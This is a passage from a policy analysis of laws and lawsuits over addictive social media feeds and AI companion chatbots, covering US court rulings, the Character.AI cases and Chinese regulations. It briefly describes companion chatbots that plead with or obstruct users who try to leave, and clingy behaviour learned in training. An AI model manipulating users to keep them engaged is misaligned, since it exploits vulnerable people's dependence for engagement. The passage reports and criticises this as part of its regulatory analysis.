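Davila also refused to suspend the provisions while the companies appealed, because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). In September the companies asked the appeals court to block enforcement. Davila's order is preliminary, and he noted that more evidence could change the result.

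Other recent rulings have also favoured states, though for different reasons. *Moody* made it harder to challenge a law in all its applications at once. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit relied on this in March 2026 when it lifted most of a block on California's design code for children's services. In June another appeals court ruled for Ohio in a case about its law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision that Masnick and Gellis (2026) attribute to moral panic. NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* calls such laws "categorically unconstitutional", a view that is hard to accept after these rulings. But the rulings do not establish that ranking is unprotected, and the Supreme Court has not yet answered the question in its *Moody* footnote.

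The distinction between content and data also limits which European ideas an American state could copy. For example, a cap on the share of a feed devoted to one sensitive theme would probably face strict scrutiny because it depends on a video's subject. SB 976 avoids this by restricting the use of personal data regardless of a video's subject.

### The Instagram and YouTube trial

American courts can also hold companies liable under existing law for designs that harm people. The main obstacle has been Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs try to avoid it by suing over features such as autoplay rather than particular posts.

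A 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM brought the first such case against social media companies to reach a jury. She testified that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and linked her later mental health problems to long use of both. Her lawyers argued that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll had contributed to compulsive use (IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026)). She also claimed the companies had failed to warn her of the risks.

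On 25 March 2026, after a six-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found both companies liable. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)). Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies appealed in July (Fortune's *YouTube appeals social media addiction verdict* (2026)).

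The jury had to decide only whether the companies' conduct had harmed one person who had used their products since childhood. The verdict is therefore compatible with the small average effects in field experiments on feeds, and it is weak evidence of how many other users these features have harmed. Another jury could reach a different conclusion about someone else.

The money matters mainly because there are so many other cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports that the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 addiction suits proceed in August without ruling on Section 230. If each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $14.4 billion, but many may fail or settle for less. For example, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools'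 Social Media Suits*.

States are also suing Meta. In a separate case, also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In a 2023 suit, a group of attorneys general accuses Meta of using features that drive excessive use by children. The Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal in that case on 10 August 2026 and declined to delay the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026).

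If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 may not, since that law shields platforms from liability for other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the mother of a ten-year-old girl sued after her daughter died following TikTok's recommendation of "blackout challenge" videos. A federal appeals court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own expression and allowed part of the case to continue. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) suggests that a platform which loses some protection under Section 230 should gain some under the First Amendment, but that Davila's order casts doubt on this trade-off. A platform could lose both protections if one court treats its recommendations as its own product and another decides that they express nothing.

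### Character.AI and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbot companies, because a model writes the words. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and users' right to receive them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech.

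Other families brought similar cases, and in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several of them, including Garcia's. Because they settled, no jury decided whether the companion had caused these deaths, and no appeals court decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters without being ordered to by a court, possibly because of the suits and the publicity around them.

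Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says adults' data will pass to the buyer but minors' accounts and data will not. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Bankruptcy turns years of private conversations into an asset for sale. It also exposes a weakness of relying on lawsuits, since people who discover an injury later may find little money left to compensate them.

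The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act before anyone sues. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement and how they use what people tell the chatbots. The orders seek information and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. The FTC could bring a case under the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A companion chatbot's plea at the end of a conversation might be deceptive under this law, but one extra minute of chatting would hardly count as the substantial injury needed to show that the plea is unfair.

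### China's rules on recommendation

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation have applied since March 2022. Under Article 17, a service must let people choose results not based on their personal characteristics, or switch recommendation off, which must take effect immediately. People can also select or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. Article 8 bans algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and Article 18 forbids using recommendation to get minors addicted to the internet.

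China's right to switch off personalised recommendations covers more services than the equivalent right in the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies only to very large services. But personalisation can stay on by default in both China and the EU, so the right helps only people who switch it off. Those people may then use the app less, as in the Douyin trial.

Article 8 does not define addiction, which gives regulators wide discretion. In November 2024 they began a campaign against "information cocoons", telling platforms to stop holding users' attention with very similar content. The European Commission has much the same concern about TikTok's rabbit holes. The maximum fine under the 2022 rules is 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, but regulators can also order a service to stop publishing new content, which would cost a large platform far more.

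The same rules require recommenders to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". They limit how companies steer users, but also require companies to steer users towards content the state prefers. Users can turn off personalisation but not the promotion of this content.

### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, from controlling content towards preventing addiction and psychological harm. The draft addressed dependence directly:

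- Providers could not make it a design goal to replace people's social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent.
- They had to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene if someone showed extreme distress or signs of addiction.
- After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up had to suggest a break.
- When a user of an emotional companion asked to leave, by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to stop promptly and could not obstruct them.

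The last of these would have banned most of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues got when they said goodbye to companion apps. It would also be easy to test, unlike the ban on design goals. That ban might also not cover clingy behaviour that a companion learned in training.

Five Chinese government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that prompted them. According to Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises, limit excessive use and give users full control over their personal data. The measures thus require companies to act on distress and overuse, whereas the American companion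 laws rely mainly on notices and procedures for suicide risk.

The draft left it unclear whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final measures apply to "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude task-oriented services such as customer service, work assistance and education. A homework helper is therefore exempt, though the EU's proposed KIDS Act might limit it. But someone who confides every night in an assistant sold for office work may be as attached to it as any companion user. Regulators will have to decide whether to classify a service by how the company describes it or by how people use it.

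To meet the duty to detect distress, a provider would have to analyse intimate conversations over time, as with the KIDS Act's safety exception, and the same analysis shows which users would be easiest to influence. Letting users control their data offers some protection, but a person who already depends on a companion may not want to delete what it remembers about them.
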